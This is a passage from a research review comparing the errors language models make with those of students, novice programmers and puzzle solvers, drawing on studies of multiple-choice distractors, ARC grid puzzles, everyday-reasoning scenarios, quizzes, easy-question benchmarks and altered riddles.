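The claim that models show no signs of ignorance when they err has more support, at least for older models. McCoy and colleagues collected fifteen wrong answers from GPT-4 and asked it to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 10. It answered 1 every time. Li and colleagues tested whether models gave higher difficulty ratings to the questions they themselves got wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the models averaged 0.56 and GPT-5 reached 0.67. This test is indirect because the models were rating how hard students would find each question, and could see the correct answer. To refute Schneier and Sanders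 on this point, researchers would have to ask models how confident they are in their own answers and find that confidence reliably lower for the wrong ones.

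## Wrong answers compared with those of students and beginners

If models absorb the false beliefs that many writers share, their wrong answers to multiple-choice questions should tend to be the ones students choose. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) tested this on 3,202 questions in mathematics, biology, physics, social science, reading and the humanities. Each question had four options, and at least 50 students had answered it. The students got 60.5% right on average. The ten models were from the freely available Qwen and Llama families and had between half a billion and 72 billion parameters.

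### Choosing the same wrong option

Liu and colleagues measured each model's preferences in two ways. First, they gave the model the question with all four options and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter from A to D. Second, they gave it only the question and calculated the probability it assigned to the full text of each answer, averaged over tokens so that long answers weren't at a disadvantage.

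They first excluded the correct answer and correlated each model's probabilities for the three distractors (the wrong options) with the shares of students who chose them. The average correlation was between 0.28 and 0.37 using the probabilities of the answer letters, but only 0.13 to 0.18 using those of the full answers. Then they counted how often each model, on the questions it got wrong, chose the distractor that students chose most often.

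| Distractor the model chose | Choosing a letter | Scoring full answers | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' favourite | 49–59% | 39–44% | 33% |
| Second most popular | 25–33% | 30–33% | 33% |
| Least popular | 12–19% | 25–29% | 33% |

Model size made little difference to these choices. When the Qwen models chose letters, the favourite's share rose from 51.6% for the smallest model to 59.3% for the largest, while the number of errors fell from 1,781 to 435.

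Liu and colleagues also devised an alignment score, which gives partial credit for the less popular distractors:

α = (share of students who chose the model's wrong answer) / (share who chose the favourite wrong answer)

In their example, 30% of students choose option B, 20% choose C and 15% choose D. A model that picks B scores 1, one that picks C scores 0.67 and one that picks D scores 0.5. A model that picks among the three at random therefore averages

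(1 + 0.67 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.72

The models that chose letters scored between 0.73 and 0.80, which would barely beat chance if the real questions were like the example. The paper gives no chance score for those questions, but its results allow a rough estimate. When the smallest Qwen model's full answers were scored, it chose among the three distractors almost at random (39%, 32% and 29% of its errors), and its alignment score was 0.65. Correcting for its slight preference for the favourite puts the score for random choice at about 0.61. By that estimate, the models that chose letters were a third to a half of the way from random choice to perfect agreement.

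Students don't all choose the same distractor either, so perfect agreement is too strict a target. In the example, 65% of students answer wrongly, and fewer than half of those choose B. If random choice scores 0.61 on the real questions, roughly 55% of students' wrong answers are the most popular distractor. A model that picks that distractor in 49% to 59% of its errors is therefore about as typical in its wrong answers as a student who errs. This is the best evidence that models' errors resemble those of students, but it concerns only the form of the errors.

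The likeness also depends heavily on the format, since most of it disappears when the model can't see the options together. Liu and colleagues suggest that the letter format is closer to what students do, because students compare options too. That's plausible, but models' answers are sensitive to the order of the options, and the paper reports no control for this.

Later authors don't always describe the result accurately. Yeltekin (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, cites Liu and colleagues' study as finding that models' errors on maths problems "do not align with the errors students make". Liu and colleagues covered six subjects, reported a moderate alignment, and warned that models may reach the same wrong answers in different ways.

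Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, did control for order. They gave 18 models about 1,050 questions from American school tests and Cambridge English exams, asked each question four times so that every option appeared once in every position, and averaged the results. They also adjusted each model's confidence to fit the students' answers as closely as possible. They then compared the models with a simple formula that gives the correct answer one fixed probability and splits the rest equally among the distractors. Only a few very large models fitted the students' answers significantly better than this formula, and only on one set of reading questions. The two studies needn't conflict, because a model can choose the popular distractor more often than chance and still match the students' proportions less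 closely than an equal split does.

Published questions raise another problem, because a model may have seen them in training, along with discussions of students' mistakes. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) used 21 questions on relative motion that were not yet public. They asked three models each question 30 times. GPT-5.2, with its reasoning switched off, averaged 73%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and Gemini 3 Flash 97%, compared with 62% for 267 first-year physics students.

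In seven of the 20 cases where a model missed a question at least once, its most common wrong answer was also the students' most common wrong answer. Random choice among three or four wrong options would produce about as many matches. Most of the matches were on questions that the model rarely missed. Of all the models' wrong answers in the 20 cases, only about one in eight was the students' most common one.

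GPT-5.2's worst failure was on a question about a drone flying straight across a river as a boat passes. The drone moves faster relative to someone on the boat than to someone on the bridge, whatever the two speeds are. About 85% of students got this right, but GPT-5.2 answered in all 30 runs that it was impossible to tell without the speeds. Its written working described the drone as flying partly along the river, then applied the physics correctly to that mistaken description. With reasoning switched on, it avoided most of its physics errors but still got this question wrong.

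The wording of one question caused another persistent error. The English translation used the word "comoving", which has a special meaning in relativity, and GPT-5.2 answered incorrectly in 97% of runs. When the researchers replaced the word with "attached", the error rate fell to 20%. Few beginners would misread the question this way, because most wouldn't know the special meaning.

Tufino and colleagues stress that each model's wrong answers were concentrated on one distractor, while the students' were spread over several. But this compares 30 answers from the same model with answers from 267 different students. A single student with a misconception would probably also pick the same distractor repeatedly if asked 30 times.

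### Predicting where students go wrong

A model might be able to predict students' errors without making them, as good teachers can. *Foundational ASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) released 1.7 million answers by 5,000 students to school maths problems and tested four models on them. On 236 multiple-choice questions, the models identified the most popular wrong option between 35.5% and 47.9% of the time, compared with 35.8% for random guessing. They identified the least popular wrong option between 20.5% and 39.7% of the time. The lowest figure came from a reasoning model and is too far below chance to be the result of guessing. When asked for the least popular wrong option, that model often named one that students did choose. Some questions had as few as ten responses, so even a perfect forecaster would have got some wrong.

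The models did worse at predicting a particular student's next answer from at least 50 earlier ones. When that answer was wrong, they predicted it exactly in only 3.7% to 13.5% of cases. Llama 3.3 was strongly biased towards predicting success. It correctly forecast 85.4% of the correct responses but only 12.6% of the incorrect ones. A tutoring program with this bias would overlook the students who most need help. Longer histories didn't improve the models' forecasts of whether a student would succeed.

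Models are somewhat better at judging which of two problems is harder. Worden and colleagues found that they chose correctly 64% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But in the exam study by Li and colleagues, the average correlation between models' difficulty ratings and the questions' actual difficulty for students was only 0.28. It was lowest for medical questions, at 0.13, and highest for mathematics, at 0.41. Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44, and GPT-5 averaged 0.34.

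Li and colleagues attribute this to the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know something struggle to imagine not knowing it. For 70% of the medical questions that students found hardest, at least 90% of the models answered correctly. Li and colleagues also argue that models' failures predict student difficulty even less well than models' difficulty ratings do. But in their own results, both correlations with student difficulty average 0.28 across the four exams, so the claim holds only in comparison with the models that are better at rating difficulty.

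Telling a model to answer as a weak student usually changed its accuracy by less than a percentage point, and GPT-4o's score on the medical questions rose from 95.2% to 96.0%. But averaging the difficulty ratings that a model gave in several student roles raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35. Li and colleagues think this happened because averaging removes noise, not because the models were simulating students.

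### Imitating a beginner on request

Telling a model to be weak doesn't specify what it should get wrong. Yeltekin took a public catalogue of 30 misconceptions about the programming language Python and had Claude Fable 5 write one multiple-choice question and one true-or-false question for each. One misconception is that Python always evaluates both parts of a condition joined by "and". Python actually stops if the first part is false, so a program can safely check that a list isn't empty before reading its first item. A beginner with this misconception will expect the program to crash on an empty list.

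Thirteen models first answered the 60 questions normally. All six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and one of the Qwen models, got every question right. Then Yeltekin told the models to answer as a student with the relevant misconception. Opus 5 gave the answer that the misconception predicts 96.7% of the time. Qwen3-coder, a model trained for programming, did so only 45% of the time and otherwise mostly gave the correct answer. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-coder would start from the misconception and then switch to solving the problem.

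Yeltekin attributes this to training on large amounts of correct code. The general-purpose Qwen3 model of the same size followed the misconception 86.7% of the time, which supports that explanation. But among the smallest models, the coding version of Qwen2.5 followed it more often than the general version did (53.4% versus 38.3%). The questions also make imitation easy, because half of them are true-or-false, and on those any deliberate wrong answer counts as following the misconception.

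Imitation is harder when the model has to work out the wrong answer itself. *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) turns 101 faulty rules from research on maths teaching into small programs that calculate what a student following each rule would answer. Nine models with 4 to 120 billion parameters solved 65.7% of the problems correctly, but when they had to apply a faulty rule from a description, only 32.3% of their answers matched the program's.

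The nine models did better when given an example of a student's error. For instance, a student who thinks that √(a² + b²) equals a + b will answer 13 for √(x² + 25) when x is 8, and should answer 11 when asked for the straight-line distance after walking 8 blocks east and 3 north. From one example of an error, the models predicted 56.1% of the student's answers to problems of the same type, but only 40.5% when the type changed, as it does in the walking problem. None of the nine models is as strong as Opus 5, so their lower scores may be due as much to the models' weakness as to the difficulty of the task.

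Opus 5 made none of these programming errors when it answered normally but nearly all of them when asked to. How well a model imitates a beginner therefore doesn't show which errors it makes in ordinary work. Liu and colleagues studied errors that models made while answering normally, so their result and Yeltekin's are about different things.

Earlier work on simulated students left the choice of error to the model. In *Synthetic Students*, MacNeil, Rogalska and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to put bugs into correct programs, and 68.8% of the bugs were outside the 18 categories of a large study of students' code. Listing those categories in the prompt reduced the figure to 6.4%. The 68.8% figure exaggerates the difference between GPT-4's bugs and students' bugs, though, because it includes loops that start or stop one step too early or too late. Students make that error so often that the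 second half of the paper is about it.

### One faulty rule across many problems

A beginner's misconception appears across a whole set of problems, as in the subtraction tests where a single faulty rule predicted every answer. Liu and colleagues measured agreement on separate questions, which can't establish that a model has such a misconception. A model might choose the wrong answers popular with students on a thousand unrelated questions without following any rule that connects them.

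The best-known possible resemblance is in comparing decimals. Some models answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and many children make the same error. *A Case Study in Knowledge Discovery and Elicitation* (Nicholson, Boneh and colleagues, 2013) describes pupils who think that 0.35 is larger than 0.4 because 35 parts are more than 4. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the models' error to tokenisation, which can split the numbers so that the last tokens to compare are 11 and 9. The errors have the same form, but the cause proposed for models can't apply to children.

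A model can contain the information it needs to compare two numbers and still give the wrong answer, so its error doesn't have to come from a false belief about numbers. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), researchers trained simple classifiers to identify the larger of two numbers from a model's internal activity. The classifiers were much more accurate than the model's stated answers. Larger and longer numbers made the stated answers less accurate but not the classifiers. A child who thinks longer decimals are larger, by contrast, lacks the information needed to answer correctly.

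Models' errors in addition more closely resemble those of a faulty procedure. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that answered without written working. These models have to write the leftmost digit first. For 147 + 255, that digit is 3 or 4, depending on whether the tens column carries. The tens digits add up to 9, so they carry only if the units do. The researchers propose that the models look just one column ahead, which is enough to determine the digit unless the tens add up to exactly 9, when the models have to guess.

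Two of the models, Mistral and Gemma, made their errors mainly in sums of that kind, but the rule fits their results less closely than Baeumel and colleagues suggest. They calculate that the rule should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to Gemma's 97.1% and Mistral's 94.6%. But they treat all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally common. With random digits, 9 is the most common sum and occurs a tenth of the time, so the prediction should be about 95%. Mistral's accuracy is still close to this corrected figure, but Gemma's is higher than the rule can explain.

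Even so, one limited method explains errors across many of these problems, as a pupil's bug does. But pupils use a different method, adding from the right so that they know the carry before they need it. A typical bug also determines the wrong answer, whereas this rule leaves two digits about equally likely. Other addition errors look more like slips. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024), about 80% of Llama 3's wrong totals had just one wrong digit when it added between four and eight numbers.

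*Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) compares models' errors on word problems with the "rational errors" of pupils who follow a faulty rule. It attributes the models' errors to a mismatch between a question's form and its meaning. This explanation implies that the errors are systematic, but the comparison with pupils is still an analogy. None of these studies shows a model, when answering normally, following one of the rules documented in beginners across a varied set of problems.

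A test for that could build on the one Nicholson and colleagues used, in which pupils pick the larger decimal in each of 24 pairs. The pairs are useful because a faulty rule predicts right answers on some pairs and wrong answers on others.

| Pair | Correct answer | If longer means larger | If shorter means larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.35 | 0.4 | Wrong | Right |
| 5.736 and 5.62 | 5.736 | Right | Wrong |
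| 4.7 and 4.08 | 4.7 | Wrong | Right |
| 0.452 and 0.45 | 0.452 | Right | Wrong |

Suppose a test has five pairs like the first and five like the second. A pupil who thinks longer decimals are larger should get the first five wrong and the other five right. If such pupils slip on 2% of pairs, about the rate that the experts behind the test expected, 82% of them will show this pattern. Someone who errs on half the pairs at random will also average 50%, so overall scores can't distinguish the two, but will show the pattern only about once in a thousand tests.

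To test a model, researchers would have to ask about each type of pair many times in separate conversations, with different values and in varied settings such as lengths, prices and plain numbers. They would identify the rule from half of the answers and use it to predict the rest. Its predictions should be more accurate than those based only on how often the model fails each type of pair. Researchers could also write the numbers in words or put spaces between the digits, which would change the tokens but not the arithmetic. If the errors then disappeared, tokenisation would be a more likely cause than a misconception.

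The rules that Chen and colleagues wrote as programs would extend the test to problems where the model has to produce an answer. Exact wrong answers are stronger evidence than a choice between two numbers. A program should also do the scoring, since models can mistake slips for misconceptions. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed pupils' errors in tutoring dialogues and labelled 61% of procedural slips as conceptual gaps, although the sample contained only six slips.

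The test would also need a control to confirm that it detects a faulty rule when there is one. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single misconception into a model, and such a model should fail in the predicted pattern.

Finding suitable material is the harder problem, because the catalogues of beginners' faulty rules cover school mathematics and introductory programming, where the best models now make few errors. If the models showed none of these rules there, that would reveal little about the errors they still make on harder work, and nobody has compiled a comparable catalogue for that work.

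## Puzzles and quizzes given to both people and models

Researchers don't need a catalogue of faulty rules if they can work out a rule from each wrong answer. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) does this for thousands of wrong answers that people and models gave to the same puzzles.

The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each one usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to infer this unfamiliar rule and apply it to a new grid, building the output cell by cell. Since there are no options to choose from, a wrong answer can take almost any form, which avoids the main weakness of the multiple-choice comparisons.

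### Faulty rules in grid puzzles

In one of these puzzles, each grid contains several shapes. The rule is to colour them all blue except the odd one out, which becomes red. The odd one out happens to be the rightmost shape in the first two of the three examples, but not in the third. A common wrong answer is to colour the rightmost shape red.

To explain such an answer, LeGris and colleagues start with a short program that solves the puzzle correctly. They give a language model the puzzle, the program and the wrong answer, and ask it to change a few lines so that the program produces that answer. They collect 15 attempts, with limits of two, four or eight changed lines. They then run the altered programs and keep only those whose output matches the wrong answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells in larger grids. In this case, a program that picks the rightmost shape instead of the least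 common one passes the test. The approach resembles the research on subtraction bugs, but nobody has to list the bugs in advance.

The human answers came from a collection with more than 1,700 participants. The method reproduced 49% of the wrong answers analysed. On half of the puzzles, the researchers also tried all 16 million possible one-line changes, which reproduced only 26% of the wrong answers. They had already removed blank answers, copies of the grids on display, and larger answers with only one or two wrong cells, which might have been misclicks. The study therefore covers mistakes and provides little evidence about slips.

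The evidence for each faulty rule is also weaker than it was for pupils' bugs, because each rule has to explain only one answer rather than a whole test. A typical wrong answer matched the output of two different programs.

The programs that reproduced human errors were simpler than the correct ones. On the 400 puzzles with hand-written solutions, they were 19% shorter on average. Some shortening was inevitable, because the method could replace lines but not add them, and it deleted any line that no longer affected the output. As a control, the researchers ran the same procedure on correct answers, and those programs were only 5% shorter. The other 14 percentage points reflect the errors themselves. For example, one puzzle requires arranging four copies of a grid in a square, each turned a further 90 degrees, but some people copied the grid four times without turning it.

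About 21% of the human errors that the method reproduced came from programs that fitted some of the examples but not all, as the rightmost-shape rule does. Another 2% came from programs that fitted every example but still gave the wrong output, so the people who made those errors had arguably found an equally good rule. LeGris and colleagues interpret the pattern as satisficing, or settling for a rule that seems good enough. That plausibly explains the rightmost-shape answer, but more than three quarters of the reproduced errors came from programs that fitted none of the examples. Either people often settled for rules that fitted no example, or the programs don't always match the rules people used.

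Rules that fitted only some examples tended to fit the first ones on the screen. People may check a rule against the examples in order and stop early. Or puzzle designers may put the simplest examples first, so a rule that leaves out a later complication still fits the early ones.

In 45% of human errors, the largest group, people chose the wrong feature, such as a shape's position instead of its rarity. They left out whole steps of the rule in 12% of errors and applied the wrong kind of transformation in 11%. Another 22% fitted none of the researchers' categories. A language model assigned these labels. In a test on 148 artificial errors of known type, the whole procedure chose the right category about three quarters of the time.

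LeGris and colleagues then gave the 400 puzzles to two freely available reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. They ran GPT-OSS at three levels of reasoning effort, which determine how much it writes before answering. Their closest comparison uses the 56 puzzles on which people and both models, at every setting, made at least one error. The human figures below cover all the puzzles with hand-written solutions, so small differences from the models mean little.

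| | Accuracy on the 400 puzzles | Extra shortening of error programs | Errors from choosing the wrong feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 14 points | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 12 points | 64% |
| GPT-OSS, high effort | 72% | 19 points | 62% |
| GPT-OSS, medium effort | 51% | 23 points | 49% |
| GPT-OSS, low effort | 25% | 29 points | 43% |

The models' errors took much the same forms as people's. When GPT-OSS reasoned less, its faulty rules became simpler, as a hurried person's might. More accurate models produced a higher share of rules that fitted some of the examples (20% for GPT-OSS at low effort, 40% for Qwen). A rule that explains two examples out of three is thus a fairly competent error, and the weakest setting more often produced rules with no recognisable relation to the right one.

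### Similar errors on different puzzles

LeGris and colleagues tested whether the errors differed in less obvious ways by training classifiers to tell people's errors from models'. The classifiers' only input was how often each basic operation, such as rotating or recolouring, had been added to or removed from the correct program. A classifier's score is how often it correctly identifies which is which when given a human error and a model error on the same puzzle, so guessing scores 0.5.

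The scores were between 0.68 and 0.77 for GPT-OSS at low and medium effort, where it was less accurate than people. They were between 0.57 and 0.63, and not reliably above chance, for Qwen and for GPT-OSS at high effort. Errors from the weak settings were easier to tell apart from people's partly because they were less systematic. An accurate model has usually worked out most of the rule and often gets only one feature wrong, as people do.

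The method also makes the errors look alike. It can reproduce only errors that are a few lines away from the correct program. This limit excluded about half of the answers from both people and the more accurate models, and the differences might be larger among those answers. The classifiers also used simple counts and had few errors from the best models to learn from.

The errors still differed in some ways. Extra arithmetic, such as doubling a number or adding one, appeared in 10% to 16% of the programs for models' errors but only about 5% of those for human errors. People more often skipped a single drawing or colouring step (about 12%, compared with 2% to 9% for models). Some of those omissions may be lapses that the filter for misclicks did not remove.

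The resemblance is much weaker in which puzzles people and models get wrong. Across all 400 puzzles, the rank correlation between people's success rates and a model's was 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model settings. Three of the four settings are the same model, which helps to explain the highest values, but even the lowest correlation between settings is well above the highest one with people. Someone may therefore recognise a model's error as one they could have made, yet have little idea beforehand which puzzles the model will fail.

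These findings are about two mid-sized models. The most capable models now solve nearly all of these puzzles, and the few errors they still make could differ from the ones described here.

### Everyday reasoning

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found closer agreement about which items are hard. They gave 142 people and 46 models short scenarios with a blank and two ways to fill it. In one, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets warmer or colder. People and models nearly always correctly chose "warmer". When the soup was on the table instead, both often still chose "warmer", although the soup would cool.

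Changes that should make no difference also affected the answers. For example, 79% of people correctly said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. Both people and models were better at working out directions relative to a distant city than to a nearby painting.

Later in the session, a second group of participants again saw the questions they had missed. They tended to give the same wrong answers and even justify them, so these errors weren't just slips. Some of the answers are defensible, though, and Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the scenarios are somewhat ambiguous. If someone turns on the stove while the stew is on the table, they are probably about to heat the stew. A model could easily learn to expect this from human writing.

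The researchers also looked inside the models for the source of the likeness. They studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Some responded mainly to the structure of a scenario, such as whether the painting was north or south of Ali, and others to incidental content, such as whether it was a painting or a mountain. Switching off the heads that responded to content reduced the models' agreement with people far more than switching off those that responded to structure. This is good evidence that the models' human-like answers depend on incidental content. It is less certain that people's answers have the same cause, since nobody can run this experiment on people.

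The agreement was much closer than on the grid puzzles for several reasons. The headline correlation of 0.89, for the small model Gemma 4 12B, compares average scores for whole categories of scenario, not individual items. In a separate set of scenarios that differed only in irrelevant content, the item-by-item correlation was 0.40, not far above the figures for the grid puzzles. The study also measured how strongly most models preferred the correct answer, not just whether they chose it.

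Gemma got 61% of the scenarios right, and people got 71%. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were more accurate, at 90% and 87%, and their answers resembled people's less because they avoided many of the common human errors. A user therefore can't expect a current model to fail on the scenarios that mislead people.

### Quizzes and word puzzles

Models know far more facts than any quiz player, so the interesting questions are the ones people find easy and models miss. In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025) compared three models with players of a Japanese quiz app on 3,968 questions. GPT-4o answered 95% correctly and the players 42%, but the players were at a disadvantage because they were racing to buzz in before the question finished.

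One question asked for the portable light used in camping whose name comes from the ancient Greek word for "torch". Two thirds of the players correctly answered "lantern", but GPT-4o often answered "torch". "Torch" repeats a word from the question, a mistake a hasty person might also make. In half of the tests, models had their highest error rate on questions that only 20% to 40% of players got wrong, so the questions that were hardest for people weren't always the hardest for models.

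Some kinds of question were also harder for the models but not for people. GPT-4o got 97% of questions right when the answer had its own Wikipedia article and 87% when it didn't. The players' success rate hardly changed, from 42% to 41%. Sugiura and colleagues also report that questions with numerical answers were harder for models than for people. Sarashina2, a model trained mainly on Japanese text, got 84% of these questions right, compared with 92% overall. GPT-4o's gap was only three percentage points and is based on about 11 wrong answers.

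*The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026), a Dutch study, gives a more reassuring result. It tested people and models on sets of three clues that all lead to one word. For example, a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a member of the legal profession lead to "advocaat". Three native speakers attempted each of the 200 puzzles. The table groups the puzzles by how many of the three speakers solved them.

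| People who solved the puzzle | Number of puzzles | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 21% | 31% | 73% |
| One | 47 | 33% | 50% | 90% |
| Two | 53 | 42% | 69% | 93% |
| All three | 57 | 56% | 79% | 95% |

All three models did better on the puzzles that more people solved. From these figures, about half of GPT-5.6 Sol's errors were on the 43 puzzles that nobody solved, compared with a little over a third of GPT-4.1's. About one in eight of Sol's errors were on puzzles that all three people solved. On this task, the stronger model's errors were more concentrated on puzzles that people also failed, the opposite of the result for everyday reasoning. A likely reason is that the same things make a word hard to find for people and models. Common words, for example, were easier for both.

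The model's wrong answers also resembled people's. When Sol or the best human solver gave a wrong word, it usually fitted one or two of the clues, much like a rule that fits only some of the examples in a grid puzzle. But the person gave up more often, leaving 47 puzzles blank, more than half of those they didn't solve. Sol left only seven blank, because it ran out of tokens while reconsidering the same candidates. The difference may partly reflect the instructions, which told the models to reply with just the word. Still, a plausible wrong word is harder for a checker to notice than a blank.

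Models fail in stranger ways on spelling puzzles. Tuck and Verma, discussed earlier, used a newspaper game in which players make as many words as they can from seven letters, always including the central one. Models nearly always missed "data" and "loll", as well as "papa", "momma" and "annotation", which more than four in five players found. These words all repeat letters, which the instructions explicitly allowed.

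Weak models do not account for the high miss rates. Thirty of the 39 model configurations were versions of Qwen3, which found less than a quarter of the valid words even at its best, but the other nine, versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, also missed some words almost every time. "Loll" was a valid answer in three puzzles, so the 39 configurations had 117 chances to find it, and they found it only twice. The nine Claude and GPT configurations had 27 of those chances, so they must have missed it at least 25 times.

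The models failed because they missed words, not because they misunderstood the rules. None of their final lists contained a word with a forbidden letter. Their success rate fell more steeply with word length than people's did. Between four-letter words and those with seven or more letters, it fell by a factor of 1.3 for people and by a factor of 1.5 to more than 71 for models.

### Errors on easy questions

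People most often call a model careless when it gets a very easy question wrong. Such mistakes are hard to measure because many standard tests contain errors. By early 2025, the best models scored about 95% on primary-school word problems, and many researchers blamed the remaining mistakes on bad questions.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked this on 15 older tests. They inspected every question that at least one model got wrong, corrected faulty answer keys and removed unclear questions to produce what they call "platinum" benchmarks. On one set of word problems, about three quarters of the models' apparent errors came from faults in the test. Still, no model was perfect on most of the cleaned tests. The best model, OpenAI's o1, had an average error rate of less than 1%.

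Some of the failures were absurd. In one question, a person who can't find a spoon stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most of the models chose the wrong answer when asked what "it" was. Vendrow and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models often failed simple problems even when they could solve harder versions of them.

Two of the errors followed a pattern. When asked which of two events happened second, Gemini 1.5 Pro worked out the order correctly and then named the first event. A person who did this once would be making a slip, but Gemini and two other models did it on more than 85% of such questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the other pattern when asked how many six-seat buses a school needs for 4,422 pupils. It correctly calculated 737, remarked that nobody can hire a fraction of a bus, and rounded up to 738, although 737 was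 already a whole number.

The bus answer looks like the work of a pupil who has learned to round up in such problems but not how to tell when it's necessary. Children made a similar error when they borrowed in every column after too many exercises that required it. However, Claude made the error much more often when the correct answer had few divisors, and in 20% of cases when it was a prime number. There's no obvious reason why a pupil's errors would depend on the number of divisors.

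Those models are now old, and current ones do much better on easy questions but still make mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related versions. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When they had to be right consistently across a family, their average fell to 86%.

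That fall is close to what unrelated errors would produce. A model with a 97% chance of getting each of four questions right would get all four right 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time if its errors were unrelated. If its errors all fell in the same few families, it would get nearly 97% of families entirely right. The five models also got at least one answer right in every family. Both results support Schneier and Sanders's description of errors as scattered, at least among questions of the same kind, although a model could still be failing the same version of a question every time.

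The errors clustered by type of task, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly for how surprising a failure would be, so their scores can't be used to estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general. *HumanSightBench* (2026) avoids this problem by establishing, independently of models' results, that people can solve its 2,876 visual questions. It also found consistent weaknesses in models.

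A person who miscounts the mugs probably did not look carefully, and will usually get it right by looking again. More reasoning helped the models much less with pictures than with text. Carelessness is a poor explanation for at least their errors with pictures, because more reasoning did little to prevent them.

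## Experiments on slips, habits and memory lapses

An error alone rarely shows whether habit, distraction or a false belief caused it, so experimenters create the conditions for one particular cause. To produce a slip, they choose a task with a strong habitual response and ask for a different one. In the Stroop test, for example, people see the word "red" printed in blue and have to name the colour of the ink. They understand the instruction, but reading is so well practised that they sometimes say "red".

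### Familiar solutions that no longer fit

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins showed that a few minutes of practice can create a habit strong enough to mislead people. He asked them to measure out an amount of water using three jars, A, B and C. Several problems in a row had the same solution, which was to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice. Later problems also had a much shorter solution, and in one of them only the shorter solution worked.

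| Jar A | Jar B | Jar C | Target | Practised recipe (B − A − 2C) | Short solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | None |
| 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C |
| 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 (wrong) | A − C |

Most people who had practised the recipe kept using it even when the short solution was available, and many failed the problem where the recipe gave the wrong amount. People who hadn't practised the recipe found that problem easy. When Luchins had people write "Don't be blind" on their papers, more of them found the short solution.

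Psychologists call this fixation the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. It is strictly closer to a rule-based mistake than to a slip, because the person means to use the long recipe and carries it out correctly. It would be a slip if they had decided to look for a shortcut and then wrote down the long recipe anyway. Most of the corresponding tests for language models also leave it unclear whether an error is a slip or a rule-based mistake.

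For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the solver only has to count the days. The researchers gave both versions to nine models, with extended reasoning switched off, and to 100 people. An "inventive" answer reinterprets the question, as the horse answer does.

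| | Original riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Inventive answers to altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 49.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 11.6% |

Memorisation explains part of the models' pattern. When given the first 40% of an original riddle, some models could continue it almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

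This difference between models and people is less clear than it looks, because the two groups didn't start with the same habit. The researchers discarded the few answers from people who already knew the riddle, and the remaining participants solved only half of the originals. Luchins's participants, by contrast, had just practised the misleading solution. A fairer comparison would teach people the original riddles first and then test them on the altered ones. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports a similar failure in models, which usually kept the old reasoning after a small change to a familiar logic puzzle.

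In another test, the habitual answer conflicts with a requirement that the question leaves unstated. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces the test to a post on the social network Mastodon. The question was whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chatbots that the poster tried said to walk, which would leave the car at home. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the error to the stated distance outweighing the unstated need to bring the car.

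*The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested this by comparing the probabilities that seven models assigned to "walk" and "drive". Between them, six of the models preferred the right answer on only 9 of 108 prompts, which covered the car wash and two similar scenarios. The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model, which preferred it on 16 of 18. The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and used a trip to a coffee shop for comparison. Mentioning a car wash made "drive" more likely by a roughly constant amount at every distance, but for short trips this wasn't enough to overcome the preference for walking. This fairly closely resembles Norman's account of the driver who forgets the fish, because the condition that should stop the habit has some influence, but too little at the moment of choice.

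### Medical questions that punish routine answers

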